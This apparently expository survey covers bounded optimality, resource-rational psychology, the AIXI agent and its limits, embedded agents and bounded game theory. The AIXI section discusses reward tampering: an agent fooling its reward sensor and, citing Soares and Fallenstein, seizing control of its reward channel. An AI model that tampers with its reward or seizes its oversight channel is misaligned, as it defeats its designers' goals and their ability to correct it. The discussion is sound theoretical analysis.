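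This result assumes that the environments stay the same during and after learning, and that the designer already knows the running times and the distribution of deadlines. The procedures learn from rewards that someone has already defined, so learning doesn't give the designer a utility function.

### What a faster machine makes up for

A small difference in hardware, such as a slightly faster instruction, can change which program is bounded-optimal, which makes it hard to prove general results. Complexity theorists avoid the same difficulty by ignoring constant factors. They consider it an advance to sort n items in n log n steps instead of n², but not to make each step twice as fast.

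Russell and Subramanian therefore define *asymptotic bounded optimality*. Let V*(l, M, n) be the lowest value that program l achieves on machine M in any environment of complexity n, and let kM be the same machine running k times faster. Program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants k and n₀ such that

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n) for every program l′ and every n > n₀.

To pass this test, a program running on a machine k times faster must do at least as well as any rival on the original machine, however complex the environment. A sorting program that takes n² steps fails because, even with k = 1,000, it is slower than a rival that takes n log₂ n steps once there are more than about 14,000 items. A larger k only raises that number.

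A constant speed-up can also make up for an unknown deadline. Russell and Subramanian build a *universal program* that runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on. With the three procedures, the programs for these first four deadlines are nothing, quick, quick and slow. Suppose a specialised program acts at time t. The universal program includes one designed for a deadline between t and 2t, and it finishes this and all the earlier ones within 4t. On a machine four times faster, it has an equally good answer by time t.

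| Program | Machine | Value with an unknown deadline of up to 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Quick, medium | Original | 0.25 |
| Universal | Original | 0.16 |
| Universal | Four times faster | 0.55 |
| Slow | Four times faster | 0.58 |

On the original machine, the universal program loses about a third of the achievable value because it runs "quick" twice and never finishes "slow". On the faster machine, it easily beats the program designed for the original machine and comes within about 4% of the best program for the faster one. In the mail sorter, the universal program on a machine four times faster had higher throughput and accuracy than the specialised programs on the original machine at every arrival rate tested.

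The universal program still needs a rule for stopping. If the machine can detect the deadline, the program stops at the deadline. If delay lowers the value of the result at a fixed rate, the designer has to supply a standard of quality, and the program stops when a procedure meets it. Russell and Subramanian call this standard an aspiration level, as Simon did.

The asymptotic definition sets no limit on k, so even a program that needs a machine a trillion times faster would qualify, although Russell and Subramanian add that they would be satisfied only if k were not enormous. The definition also doesn't cover environments with complexity below n₀, which may include every environment the agent will meet.

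### Comparing programs at every budget

Asymptotic bounded optimality compares programs while allowing one of them a faster machine. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) compares them at every amount of work. A system's *grasp* of a task is the set of performance levels it can reach with each work budget, given a fixed limit on the information it receives with the task. One system's grasp dominates another's if the first system can reach every level the second can, using no more work than the second needs.

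If quick and slow were separate systems, neither would be better at every time budget. Slow reaches a quality that quick never does, but quick has an answer after 2 seconds and slow has none until 7. Either could therefore come out ahead in a test at a single budget.

The systems being compared must receive the same information, because a hint can replace work. Suppose a program has to find a 20-bit code by trying the possibilities in order, and the right code comes last. Without a hint, it needs 2²⁰ tests, or about a million. Each bit of the code it receives in advance halves that number, so ten bits leave 1,024 tests. If one system received ten bits and the other none, the comparison would measure the effect of the hint.

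Sunehag also gives an example for systems that succeed only some of the time, such as language models, which usually pick each word partly at random. Two versions of a system use the same work for each attempt, and they can check an answer without error. One version succeeds in 1/10 of attempts and the other in 2/5. The number of attempts needed for 90% reliability is the smallest k for which

1 − (1 − success rate)ᵏ ≥ 0.9,

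which is 22 for the first version and 5 for the second. With only five attempts, the first would succeed 41% of the time and the second 92%. For 99% reliability they need 44 and 10.

Given the option to pick, both versions can produce the right answer in a single attempt with the same amount of work. They differ only when they have to find the answer themselves, so comparing what each can produce would miss the difference. The figures also depend on the systems having a way to check whether an answer is correct. Without one, they would have no basis for stopping, and extra attempts could make them return a wrong answer.

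Another reason to evaluate the complete program is that budgets that suit each step separately can be too small when added together. Sunehag describes a procedure with two independent stages, each of which takes 1 unit of work 90% of the time and 11 units otherwise. A budget of 1 is enough for either stage 90% of the time, but a budget of 2 is enough for both only 81% of the time. The whole procedure needs a budget of 12 to finish at least 90% of the time, although it uses only 4 units on average.

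### Finding the program

The mail sorter's designer could find the best list because the machine ran only lists. A general-purpose computer also has a best program, but it may be impossible to find in practice because there are far too many programs to try.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) separates this practical obstacle from a logical one. Its negative results about searching for better programs rely on programs that may run forever. They no longer apply if the searcher limits how long each program may run, how many candidates to consider and how long each may take to generate. A program scores 1 if it halts within the time limit and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. With these limits, there is a search that always finishes, and any program it returns scores higher than the one it started with. The result doesn't cover candidates outside the search limits.

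Sunehag describes a search that tests every routine up to a certain length and picks the one that takes the least total work on a set of training tasks. A routine may run forever, so the search alternates each routine's steps with those of an exhaustive method that is certain to finish. Using the exhaustive method alone is also an option, so the winner never takes more total work on the training tasks than that method does. For routines of up to 20 bits, the search tests about two million candidates on every task.

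The winning routine may save no work on other tasks, because a routine can win by storing the answers to the training tasks. As with the 8-second deadline, the designer then has a program that is optimal for the listed cases and possibly poor elsewhere. Adding more varied tasks reduces this risk but lengthens the search.

Bounded optimality is usually more practical as a standard for comparing programs than as an instruction to find the best one. Russell and Subramanian expected that strict optimality would be hard to achieve once designers considered a larger space of programs, and that learning would play a large part in finding good designs.

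### Explaining people as well-designed programs

Psychologists use the same definition in reverse. They observe behaviour that looks irrational and ask whether it could come from the best program for a limited brain. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best heuristic for a person in a given situation as the one, among those the brain can execute, with the highest

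expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and mental resources used.

The cost is whatever the person could have gained by using that time and attention for something else.

A researcher first states the problem that some mental ability solves, then assumes a set of basic mental operations and the resources each one uses. The researcher next derives the algorithm that makes the best use of those operations and tests its predictions against data. If the predictions fail, the researcher revises the assumptions and starts again. Because the assumptions can be revised in this way, the method is open to the objection that it has too many free parameters.

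According to Lieder and Griffiths, people don't solve the optimisation problem when they make a decision. Evolution, childhood development and learning have usually solved it already and left them with a simple rule. Similarly, the programmer works out in advance that `choose_move` should stop at a lead of two. People's rules may not be optimal, because evolution and learning are themselves limited.

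The *anchoring bias* is a good test case. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. They then asked for an exact estimate, and the estimates were closer to the random number than they should have been. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from an initial guess, the *anchor*, and don't adjust it enough. If people stop adjusting because more thought isn't worth the time, they should adjust less when their time is more valuable and more when errors have worse consequences.

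Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested this with predictions about buses. They recruited 30 people online and excluded six who misunderstood the task. Participants saw a bus timetable, ten earlier departure times and the time a passenger reached the stop, then predicted when the passenger would get on a bus. Each prediction earned up to 100 points, worth one cent. Everyone made 20 predictions in each of four conditions, which combined a time penalty of either 0 or 30 points per second with an error penalty of either 0 or 10 points per unit of error.

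On average, participants predicted as if they had started from a delay of about 7.5 minutes and moved 41% of the way to the actual delay. The table shows how far they moved in each condition.

| | Errors cost nothing | Errors cost points |
|---|---|---|
| Time costs nothing | 43.6% | 57.8% |
| Time costs points | 19.6% | 42.5% |

Charging for time reduced the average adjustment from 50.7% to 31.0%, and charging for errors raised it from 31.6% to 50.1%. Both effects were in the predicted direction and far too large to attribute to chance.

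The percentages don't measure how irrational the participants were, because departure times were partly random and even an ideal predictor would have stayed closer to the average than the true delays did. The differences between conditions are better evidence, because the task was equally unpredictable in all four. In a second experiment, Lieder and colleagues supplied the anchors by first asking whether the passenger would leave before or after a certain time. The average prediction was about 12 minutes with a late anchor and 10 with an early one, which supports the idea that people were adjusting from an anchor.

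The results show that people respond to the penalties, but not that they respond optimally. When participants lost points for time but not for errors, someone who cared only about points would have clicked immediately without adjusting. Participants still moved 19.6% of the way. They may have valued accuracy for its own sake, and a researcher could add this to their utility, but the experiment didn't measure it. The experiment also used only two levels of each penalty, so it couldn't show whether people adjust their effort gradually or switch between a fast and a slow way of estimating, as Lieder and colleagues acknowledge.

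Lieder and Griffiths review some less favourable evidence. When people judge whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right, they gather more information than they would under the best policy. Lieder and Griffiths consider it too early to know how resource-rational people are, and present the analysis mainly as a method for building precise models.

The predictions depend on which limits the researcher assumes. *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (2026) models someone learning a sequence as a search for a program that reproduces it. The learner has limited memory, and a shorter program takes less memory to store but may reproduce the sequence less accurately. The learner also has limited computation, so they may never find a good program even if it would be short enough to remember. Two learners could make the same number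 of mistakes, one because of too little memory and the other because of too little time to search, and only the second would benefit from more time.

Lieder and Griffiths recommend measuring such limits independently, for example by testing processing speed or working memory. They also point out that the method is hard to apply when people are in a new environment or their mistakes have few consequences, because evolution and learning have had little chance to improve the mechanism in those cases.

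Even accurate measurements may not identify a single mechanism, because several may perform almost equally well. In the example with the three procedures, running medium alone and running quick first both achieve the optimal score of 0.25. After 4 seconds, however, a person running medium alone has no answer, while a person who ran quick first has a poor one. A researcher would therefore have to interrupt people to find out which program they use.

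## Specifying an agent with unlimited computation first

A designer who aims for bounded optimality starts from a particular machine, but some researchers first specify a program that would solve the problem given unlimited computing power. This step, called *unbounded analysis*, is meant to help them understand the problem before they look for a version of the program that a real computer can run.

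A standard example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. He argued correctly that it was a hoax with a person hidden inside, but he also argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that gears can carry out a calculation, as in Charles Babbage's calculating machine, because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no particular move follows from a chess position. Even if the machine's own move did, its opponent's would not.

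In a 1950 paper on computer chess, Claude Shannon described how a program could choose the best move without knowing how the opponent will reply. It can build a tree of every legal move and every reply, then work back from the finished games to the best move now. The tree is finite because a game is a draw once 50 moves pass without a capture or a pawn move. No computer could search all of it, so Shannon also described searching smaller trees that stop mid-game, with a rough score for each position where they stop. Researchers had found several more ideas, including ways to skip branches safely, by the time Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

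Proponents conclude from this that someone who can't write the program even with unlimited computing doesn't yet understand the task. *MIRI's Approach* (2015), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, separates problems that we could solve by brute force on a computer the size of Jupiter from problems that we couldn't. Playing perfect chess is in the first group. Writing a program that fills the universe with as much diamond as possible is in the second, even though "diamond" has a simple definition in terms of carbon atoms and their bonds. Similarly, Hutter observed in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) that unlimited computing would make chess trivial but not driving a car, because even defining the driving problem is hard.

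The lesson is about understanding a task, but people can sometimes build what they don't understand. MIRI's essay itself notes that researchers were making neural networks more capable without a theory of why they worked so well.

### AIXI, term by term

The fullest example of an unbounded agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, still treat this theory as the end point of a scale of machine intelligence. At each step t, the agent takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ. It chooses its action by this formula, where the brackets after each operator show what it ranges over:

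aₜ = argmax(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(eₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₜ + … + rₘ] × w

w = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p for which U(p, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ

U is a *universal machine*, a computer that can run any program. Each program p is a hypothesis about the world. It takes the agent's actions as input and outputs percepts. Its length in bits is ℓ(p), and each additional bit halves its weight. The agent learns because only programs that reproduce everything it has seen so far contribute to w. The rest of the formula is backward induction from the last step, m. It takes the maximum over the agent's actions and averages over percepts, which the agent can't control.

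Suppose the agent is at its last step, and only two programs, of 10 and 12 bits, fit its history. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The shorter program predicts a reward of 0.5 for going left and 0.4 for going right. The longer one predicts 0 for left and 1 for right. Going left has an expected reward of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, and going right has an expected reward of 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.52, so the agent goes right.

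Infinitely many programs fit any history. Some of them run forever without producing the next percept, and no algorithm can always tell which. So no computer, however large, could run AIXI exactly. A program can only approach AIXI's choices in the limit.

### What the formula leaves open

Hutter presented AIXI as a theory without adjustable parameters, but someone who wanted to build it would still have several choices to make.

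One is the reference machine U. A program's length depends on the machine that runs it, just as a text's length depends on the language it is written in. If another machine needed 20 bits for the longer program in the example, that program's probability would fall to about 0.001, and the agent would go left. *Solomonoff induction*, the theory of prediction that AIXI builds on, also depends on the choice of machine, and *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) still defines its prior relative to one fixed machine.

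The prior is also a choice. Weighting programs by 2^(−ℓ(p)) favors simple explanations. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, also allow other weights, such as 1/(i(i + 1)) for the ith environment on a list, which gives earlier environments more weight.

Changing the horizon m can reverse a decision. If one action gives a reward of 1 now and nothing later, and another gives nothing for ten steps and then 1 at every step, an agent with m = 10 takes the first and an agent with m = 100 takes the second. A designer can replace m with a discount on later rewards, but then has to choose the discount.

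The designer also chooses the reward, and this is a problem for the diamond program. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that output percepts. The formula compares the rewards these programs predict, but it can't look inside them to count carbon atoms. The designer could attach a sensor that gives a reward for diamond, but the agent might then get more reward by tampering with the sensor than by making diamond. MIRI's essay therefore claims only that we could brute-force problems in which the score comes out of an indestructible box. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) expect agents that are very good at maximising such rewards to seize control of the channel that delivers them. Hutter thought that AIXI would probably resist tampering where rewards served its survival, because tampering was unlikely to help it survive. But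 survival matters in the formula only as a means to later rewards, so an agent that could tamper safely would have no reason not to.

Finally, the formula fixes a boundary between agent and world. Hutter models them as two machines that exchange actions and percepts but can't read or change each other's working memory. The choices of machine and boundary also arise in theories that, unlike AIXI, account for the amount of computation used. Sunehag's theory of grasp counts every unit of work, but Sunehag still has to choose a reference machine and decide which parts belong to the system.

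### How a bad reference machine ruins the agent

For pure prediction, the choice of reference machine matters little. When a Solomonoff predictor forecasts a computable sequence of bits, changing the machine changes the total number of errors by at most a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that AIXI has no such guarantee. Unlike a predictor, which sees the right answer whatever it guessed, an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes.

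Their main construction is the *dogmatic prior*. It starts with any computable policy, such as "always pull the left lever", and a world that behaves normally while the agent follows this policy but gives it zero reward forever once it deviates. The reference machine is then chosen so that this world has a very short program. Suppose this gives the punishing world a probability of 10/11 and leaves 1/11 for the usual mixture of hypotheses, with rewards between 0 and 1. Deviating is then worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09. If the agent expects the left lever to give an average reward of 0.2, it will keep pulling it, even if the right lever would give a reward of 1 every time. It never learns that deviating would go unpunished, because the two hypotheses predict the same percepts for as long as it pulls the left lever.

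The machine behind this prior needn't look strange at first. With the numbers above, it can run any program written for the ordinary machine by adding at most four bits. Leike and Hutter considered accepting only machines that can simulate some standard machine, and be simulated by it, with few extra bits, but someone would still have to choose the standard machine.

If the favoured policy predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the rest wrong, AIXI will do the same and score worse than random guessing. This does not happen to an agent that looks only one step ahead, because a threat of later punishment has no effect on it. For an agent with a finite lifetime, there is also a machine that makes every policy optimal. Each program on this machine begins with a string of bits that scrambles the agent's actions before they reach the world. All the scramblings are equally likely,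 so the agent expects the same percepts whatever it does.

These results undermine the earlier claims that AIXI is optimal. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that this is true of every policy. For any policy and any rival that differs from it somewhere, some computable environment leads both to the point where they first differ, then gives the original policy a reward of 1 at every step and the rival nothing.

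Shane Legg and Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence that averages a policy's rewards over all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. AIXI also gets the highest possible score on this measure, but only if the measure and the agent use the same reference machine. With a different machine, AIXI's score can be close to the minimum, and for some machines doing nothing scores close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, though they say it may still serve as a gold standard.

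AIXI still learns to predict the results of its own actions. An agent can't be expected to succeed in every environment, as an example in Hutter's 2003 paper shows. In each of two worlds, one first action leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other leads to 0 forever, but the good action in one world is the bad action in the other. No agent that starts without knowing which world it is in can do well in both.

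More exploration would help with the levers. Tor Lattimore designed an agent that explores enough for its average performance to approach the best achievable from the situations it reaches, whichever reference machine is used. It must therefore try actions it considers very likely to be disastrous. It can also meet this standard while stuck in a trap, where even the best available policy earns almost nothing.

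### AIXItl, the version with limits

Hutter also described a program that a computer could run in principle. *AIXItl* competes with all programs of up to l bits that take at most t units of time per step. It works as follows:

1. Go through every possible proof up to a chosen length. Keep each program for which some proof shows that it never overstates the reward it can expect.
2. Discard the programs longer than l bits.
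3. Run each remaining program for at most t units of time. Each returns an action and a claim about future reward, and a program that runs out of time counts as claiming zero.
4. Take the action with the highest claim, observe the percept and return to step 3.

The proofs matter because a worthless program could otherwise win every round by promising enormous rewards.

Each step takes on the order of t × 2^l time. A program of 100 bits is about as long as 12 characters of text, and there are about 10³⁰ such programs. At a millisecond each, one action would take roughly 4 × 10¹⁹ years. Searching the proofs takes even longer, but it happens only once. Hutter's first paper on the model, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), applies a related time-limited agent to chess. That agent beats any brute-force program that takes time t, but needs 2^l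 times as long.

AIXItl is guaranteed to be at least as good as its competitors only in the sense that it always acts on the highest justified claim about expected reward. The guarantee doesn't cover programs that play well but can't justify their moves, or programs that need a very long proof to show they don't overstate their expected reward. The winning program may change from step to step, so each program has to be able to continue plans that another began, which Hutter compares to taking over someone else's chess game. The claims are about expected reward under AIXI's own prior, so a bad reference machine harms AIXItl as much as it harms AIXI.

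### When the agent is part of its world

Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches a screen and presses buttons but doesn't run on the console. A real agent runs on hardware that the world can damage. Hutter gives the example of a robot that works perfectly until its battery is almost empty, then stops permanently before it has time to learn that it should have recharged. The designer would have to build in some self-maintenance from the start, as evolution did with reflexes.

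AIXI also doesn't consider any world that contains AIXI itself. This is because its hypotheses are all computable, or at least a program can approximate them from below, while AIXI is harder to compute than any of them.

An obvious repair is to treat the agent's actions as part of the data, so that a single program must explain both actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter were apparently the first to analyse this approach in detail, though researchers had generally assumed it would fail. They call the agent *joint AIXI* and test it in a world where the agent picks 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never comes to assign reliably high probability to the reward matching the action.

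This result assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and joint AIXI's own choices might never produce such a sequence. The modeller can also partly remedy the problem by rescaling the agent's probabilities to add up to 1, since they can add up to less when some programs stop producing output. The agent then eventually learns to predict any deterministic world, whatever the actions. Whether the same is true of worlds with chance events is an open question.

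Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further in 2012 and modelled the agent as only a collection of bits in the memory of the machine that runs the world. Wyeth and Hutter think this captures every problem of being embedded in the world, but doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

They prefer an approach based on a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the device. It sometimes answers at random to avoid contradicting itself. A version of AIXI with such an oracle can include itself among its hypotheses. A program can approximate this agent, and its answers improve the longer it runs. But the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear what the model implies about an agent that rewrites itself to reason better.

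*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of oracle for an agent whose hypotheses describe the whole universe, including its own policy. The agent predicts its own actions along with its percepts. Its prior favours universes that contain similar agents, because a program that describes two copies of one agent can be shorter than a program that describes two different agents. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent treats its own choice as evidence about its twin's choice, and cooperates. The agent's beliefs no longer contain a boundary between itself and its environment, but its prior still depends on a reference machine.

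### Objections and replies

An idealisation can remove the problem the researcher wanted to study. Suppose an agent has to decide whether to hand over its work to a successor. With unlimited computation, the agent can simulate the successor exactly and approve it if the results are good. But the simulation has to fit inside the agent, so the agent must be larger than its successor. The model therefore excludes the most interesting case, in which the successor is more capable than the agent. It also avoids the main difficulty, which is how to trust a program whose actions the agent can't work out in advance.

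Proponents agree that this is a bad model, and they use it to improve the next one. They then require the agent to approve its successor without knowing exactly what the successor will do, for example by searching for proofs about its design. This is still unrealistic, but it restores the difficulty, because Löb's theorem implies that a consistent theory can't prove that everything it proves is true. An agent therefore can't simply prove that a successor with the same axioms will reason soundly. The reply is reasonable, though it depends on someone noticing what the first model left out, and one warning sign of such an omission is that the paper was very easy to write.

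A modeller can also hide the difficulty in an undefined term. Adding "the value of any damage to the agent's own hardware" to AIXI's formula makes the formula look complete, but nobody could code the term, so it fails the same test as the philosopher's G.

A second objection is that nobody can watch an agent fail if its code can't run. Proponents reply that a programmer can discover a missing piece at a whiteboard. That is true of missing pieces, but a mistaken belief about a complete specification can last much longer. Thirteen years passed between Hutter's proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal and the proof that every policy is. The flaw was in the standard of optimality rather than the agent, so mathematical analysis eventually revealed it, while running the code probably would not have.

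Hutter (2012) reports in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* that an approximation of AIXI learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. The theory can therefore inspire working programs, but these results are weak evidence about how AIXI itself would behave.

The third objection is that practical agents may look nothing like the ideal ones. In 2016, anonymous reviewers assessed several MIRI papers for the funder Open Philanthropy. One expected real agents to rely on rules of thumb and use logic only when it helped. Soares (2016) replied, in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, that if rules of thumb approximate something that wouldn't work, they probably won't work well either. Another reviewer pointed out that an algorithm that goes through all proofs would become unmanageable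 before it gave any reasonable probabilities. Soares replied that he wasn't looking for practical algorithms, and that even a program far too slow to use was progress because the existing ideals of inductive reasoning were uncomputable.

That reply covers only rules of thumb that approximate the ideal. Chess provides evidence on both sides. Deep Blue searched only a small part of Shannon's tree, and Soares and Fallenstein argue that it would have been hard to justify confidence in any chess heuristic before people understood trees and backtracking. But Sunehag mentions a neural network that plays strong chess without searching when it chooses a move. Its training still relied on tree search, because it learned from the values that a conventional chess engine had assigned to moves by searching.

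## Modelling several bounded agents together

An agent's bounded-optimal program may depend on the program that another agent in its environment runs. Game theorists therefore look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a choice of strategies in which no player would gain if only that player changed strategy. Limiting the players' computation can create new equilibria and can also remove ones that exist without the limits.

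### Machines that can't count the rounds

Suppose two players play a prisoner's dilemma ten times, and both know there are ten rounds. In each round they earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator 0. Players with no computational limits defect in round ten, because nothing comes after it. Their moves in round nine therefore can't affect round ten, so they defect in round nine as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Each earns 10 in total, but would have earned 30 if both had always cooperated.

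Now suppose each player has to submit a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of states. Each state has a move attached to it, and the current state and the other player's move determine the next state. The machine below is called *grim*:

```
start --> [FRIENDLY: play C] -- other played D --> [PUNISHING: play D]
           stays here while                         stays here
           the other plays C                        for good
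```

Two grim machines cooperate throughout and earn 30 each. A player who cooperated nine times and then defected would earn 9 × 3 + 4 = 31, but this takes ten states. While the other player cooperates, the machine receives the same input every round, so once it returns to an earlier state it repeats the same loop. A nine-state machine that cooperates for nine rounds must return to a state it has already used by round ten, so it cooperates again. If it is to defect against grim at all, it must first do so by round nine. Defecting first in round nine earns 8 × 3 + 4 + 1 = 29, because grim defects in round ten.

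A pair of grim machines is therefore an equilibrium when the limit is two to nine states. With a limit of one state, neither player can punish, so both defect. With ten or more, a player can follow any list of ten moves, so cooperation unravels again if each player settles on a single machine.

Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that players whose machines have far more states than the game has rounds can still come close to full cooperation if they choose their machines at random. Ariel Rubinstein explains in *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998) that the number of states can grow as a fixed power of the number of rounds, as long as the game is long enough. In equilibrium, the machines have to use their states for something other than counting rounds.

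Rubinstein illustrates this with a game in which machines also send messages, adapted here to the payoffs above. Each player picks one of 1,000 messages at random, and the other player's machine has to keep repeating it. A machine needs a separate state for each message it might have to repeat, which uses up nearly all its states. A machine that counts to the end of a 100-round game after one particular message needs 99 more states, so it can't repeat 99 of the other messages. Counting gains the player 1 point in about one game in 1,000, but in about one game in ten the machine fails to repeat a message, the other machine starts defecting, and the player loses nearly 200 points.

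In Neyman's game, the players use their moves as messages. Ten rounds of cooperating or defecting can encode 1,024 messages, so the players lose only a little cooperation at the start.

Rubinstein doubts that any of this explains why people cooperate. He expects that even talented players with plenty of time wouldn't defect immediately in a short game, and suggests that backward induction isn't part of ordinary reasoning.

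### A cap and a price

A modeller can penalise each state a machine uses instead of capping the number of states. Rubinstein compares the two approaches in a game of T rounds that ends as soon as anyone stops cooperating. Players earn 3 each for every round in which both continue. If only one stops, that player earns 5 and the other earns nothing. If both stop, they earn 1 each. Against a partner who never stops, the best plan is to stop in round T, which earns 2 more than continuing. A machine needs T states to do this, but only one state to continue in every round.

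With a cap of B states, never stopping is an equilibrium if B < T. With a price of c per state, it is an equilibrium if

c × (T − 1) ≥ 2.

For 101 rounds, a cap of 100 states or a penalty of 0.02 is enough to make cooperation possible. Neither guarantees it, because both players stopping in round one is also an equilibrium in both versions.

The cap and the price have similar effects here because the game ends when someone stops, so no machine needs a state for punishing. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma they can have opposite effects. *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory* (Rubinstein, 2018) considers players who meet forever and care first about their average payoff, then prefer machines with fewer states. When two grim machines play each other, neither uses its punishing state, so one player drops that state and always cooperates. The other player can then defect every time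 without being punished. Under a cap, a player gains nothing by dropping the unused state, so the threat of punishment remains.

Rubinstein and Dilip Abreu found that players can still cooperate if they use the punishing state at the start:

```
start --> [SHOW OFF: play D] -- other played D --> [COOPERATE: play C]
                             <-- other played D --
          (the machine stays in its state if the other played C)
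```

When two of these machines play each other, both defect once and then cooperate forever, earning an average of 3 each. Neither player can drop a state without earning less. Against this machine, a player who always defects alternates between earning 1 and 4, for an average of 2.5, and a player who always cooperates earns 0.

This equilibrium depends on when players can drop states. The machines never return to "show off" after round one. Rubinstein showed that if players can also drop states they will no longer use, they can only defect forever or take turns exploiting each other.

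The result also depends on which computational resources the model penalizes. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) explains cooperation in a game of known length by lowering players' payoffs when they use memory. Its players use *tit for tat*, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Defecting only at the end requires memory to keep track of the round. If players discount later payoffs by 5% a round, an extra point in round 100 is worth only about 0.006 at the start, so even a small memory penalty outweighs it. This explanation requires that copying the last move carry no penalty. Tit for tat has two states as an automaton, so if each state were penalized, a player would replace it with a one-state automaton that always cooperates.

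### When randomising costs extra

In rock-paper-scissors, players with unlimited computation have one equilibrium, in which each plays every move with probability one third. Halpern and Pass subtract a penalty for complexity from each player's payoff. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the penalty is 1 for a program that always makes the same move and 2 for a program that randomises.

Against any opponent, at least one fixed move does as well as any random mixture, because the mixture's expected payoff is an average of the fixed moves' payoffs. The fixed move also avoids the penalty for randomising, so nobody randomises in equilibrium. But two fixed moves can't be an equilibrium either, because a player who ties or loses would switch to the winning move. The game therefore has no equilibrium, however small the penalty for randomising.

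One way to restore an equilibrium is to make randomising free. According to *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015), Halpern and Pass showed that an equilibrium then always exists. Making only a limited number of steps free may not be enough. In a second version of the game, the first 10,000 steps of computation are free, later steps have a cost, and the program can randomise only by tossing fair coins. This version has no equilibrium either. After T tosses, every probability is a whole number divided by 2ᵀ, which is never exactly one third. The program could toss twice, assign three of the four results to rock, paper and scissors, and toss again after the fourth, but it might have to continue past any limit.

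The modeller can also accept an *approximate equilibrium*, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount ε by switching. In the version with free steps, players can toss 10,000 times and play rock if they still have no result, which makes ε tiny. With costs of 1 and 2, however, some player can always gain at least 1, the value of a win, by switching, so an approximate equilibrium gives little guidance on how to play that game.

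Halpern and Pass assume that players already know the computational penalty for each program and which program is best, so players incur no penalty for finding the best one. They also point out that a modeller can make any computable strategy optimal by setting a large enough penalty on every alternative. A penalty that the modeller chose to fit a behaviour therefore doesn't explain that behaviour.

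### Programs that read each other

In all these games, a machine can respond to the other machine's moves but can't inspect it. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied players who submit programs that can read each other's source code. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of such programs in which neither player would gain by submitting a different one. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, gives a simple example, which in Python-like code is

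```
def is_me_bot(opponent):
    if opponent == SOURCE_OF_IS_ME_BOT:
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

In a single prisoner's dilemma, two copies of the program cooperate and earn 3 each. A player who submits any other program faces defection and earns at most 1. In the twin dilemma, the modeller guaranteed that both players would make the same choice, whereas here each program checks for itself.

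The check is fragile. If one player adds a comment to the code or rewrites it in another language, both programs defect. *FairBot* avoids this by looking for a proof about what the opponent does:

```
def fair_bot(k, opponent):
    if provable("opponent cooperates with fair_bot(k)", k):
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

Here k is the maximum proof length, in characters. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a defector.

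Two FairBots cooperate with each other if their budget k is large enough, even though each seems to be stuck waiting for proof that the other will cooperate. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and none gave the right answer with a valid argument. Let p(k) be the statement that two FairBots with budget k cooperate. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, both will find it and cooperate, which makes p(k) true. The proof system can prove this implication from the code, and p(k) then follows by Löb's theorem. The same theorem led the five-and-ten agent to take the smaller sum.

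### How large a proof budget has to be

Löb's original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs. Critch proved a version for a budget f(k). If the system proves for every k that a proof of p(k) within f(k) characters would make p(k) true, then p(k) is true for every k above some threshold. The budget has to grow faster than

E(c × log k), for any constant c,

where E(n) is the number of characters needed to prove that some proof of n characters exists. Critch expects E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in practical systems, so the budget only has to outgrow log k. FairBot's budget is k itself, which is easily enough.

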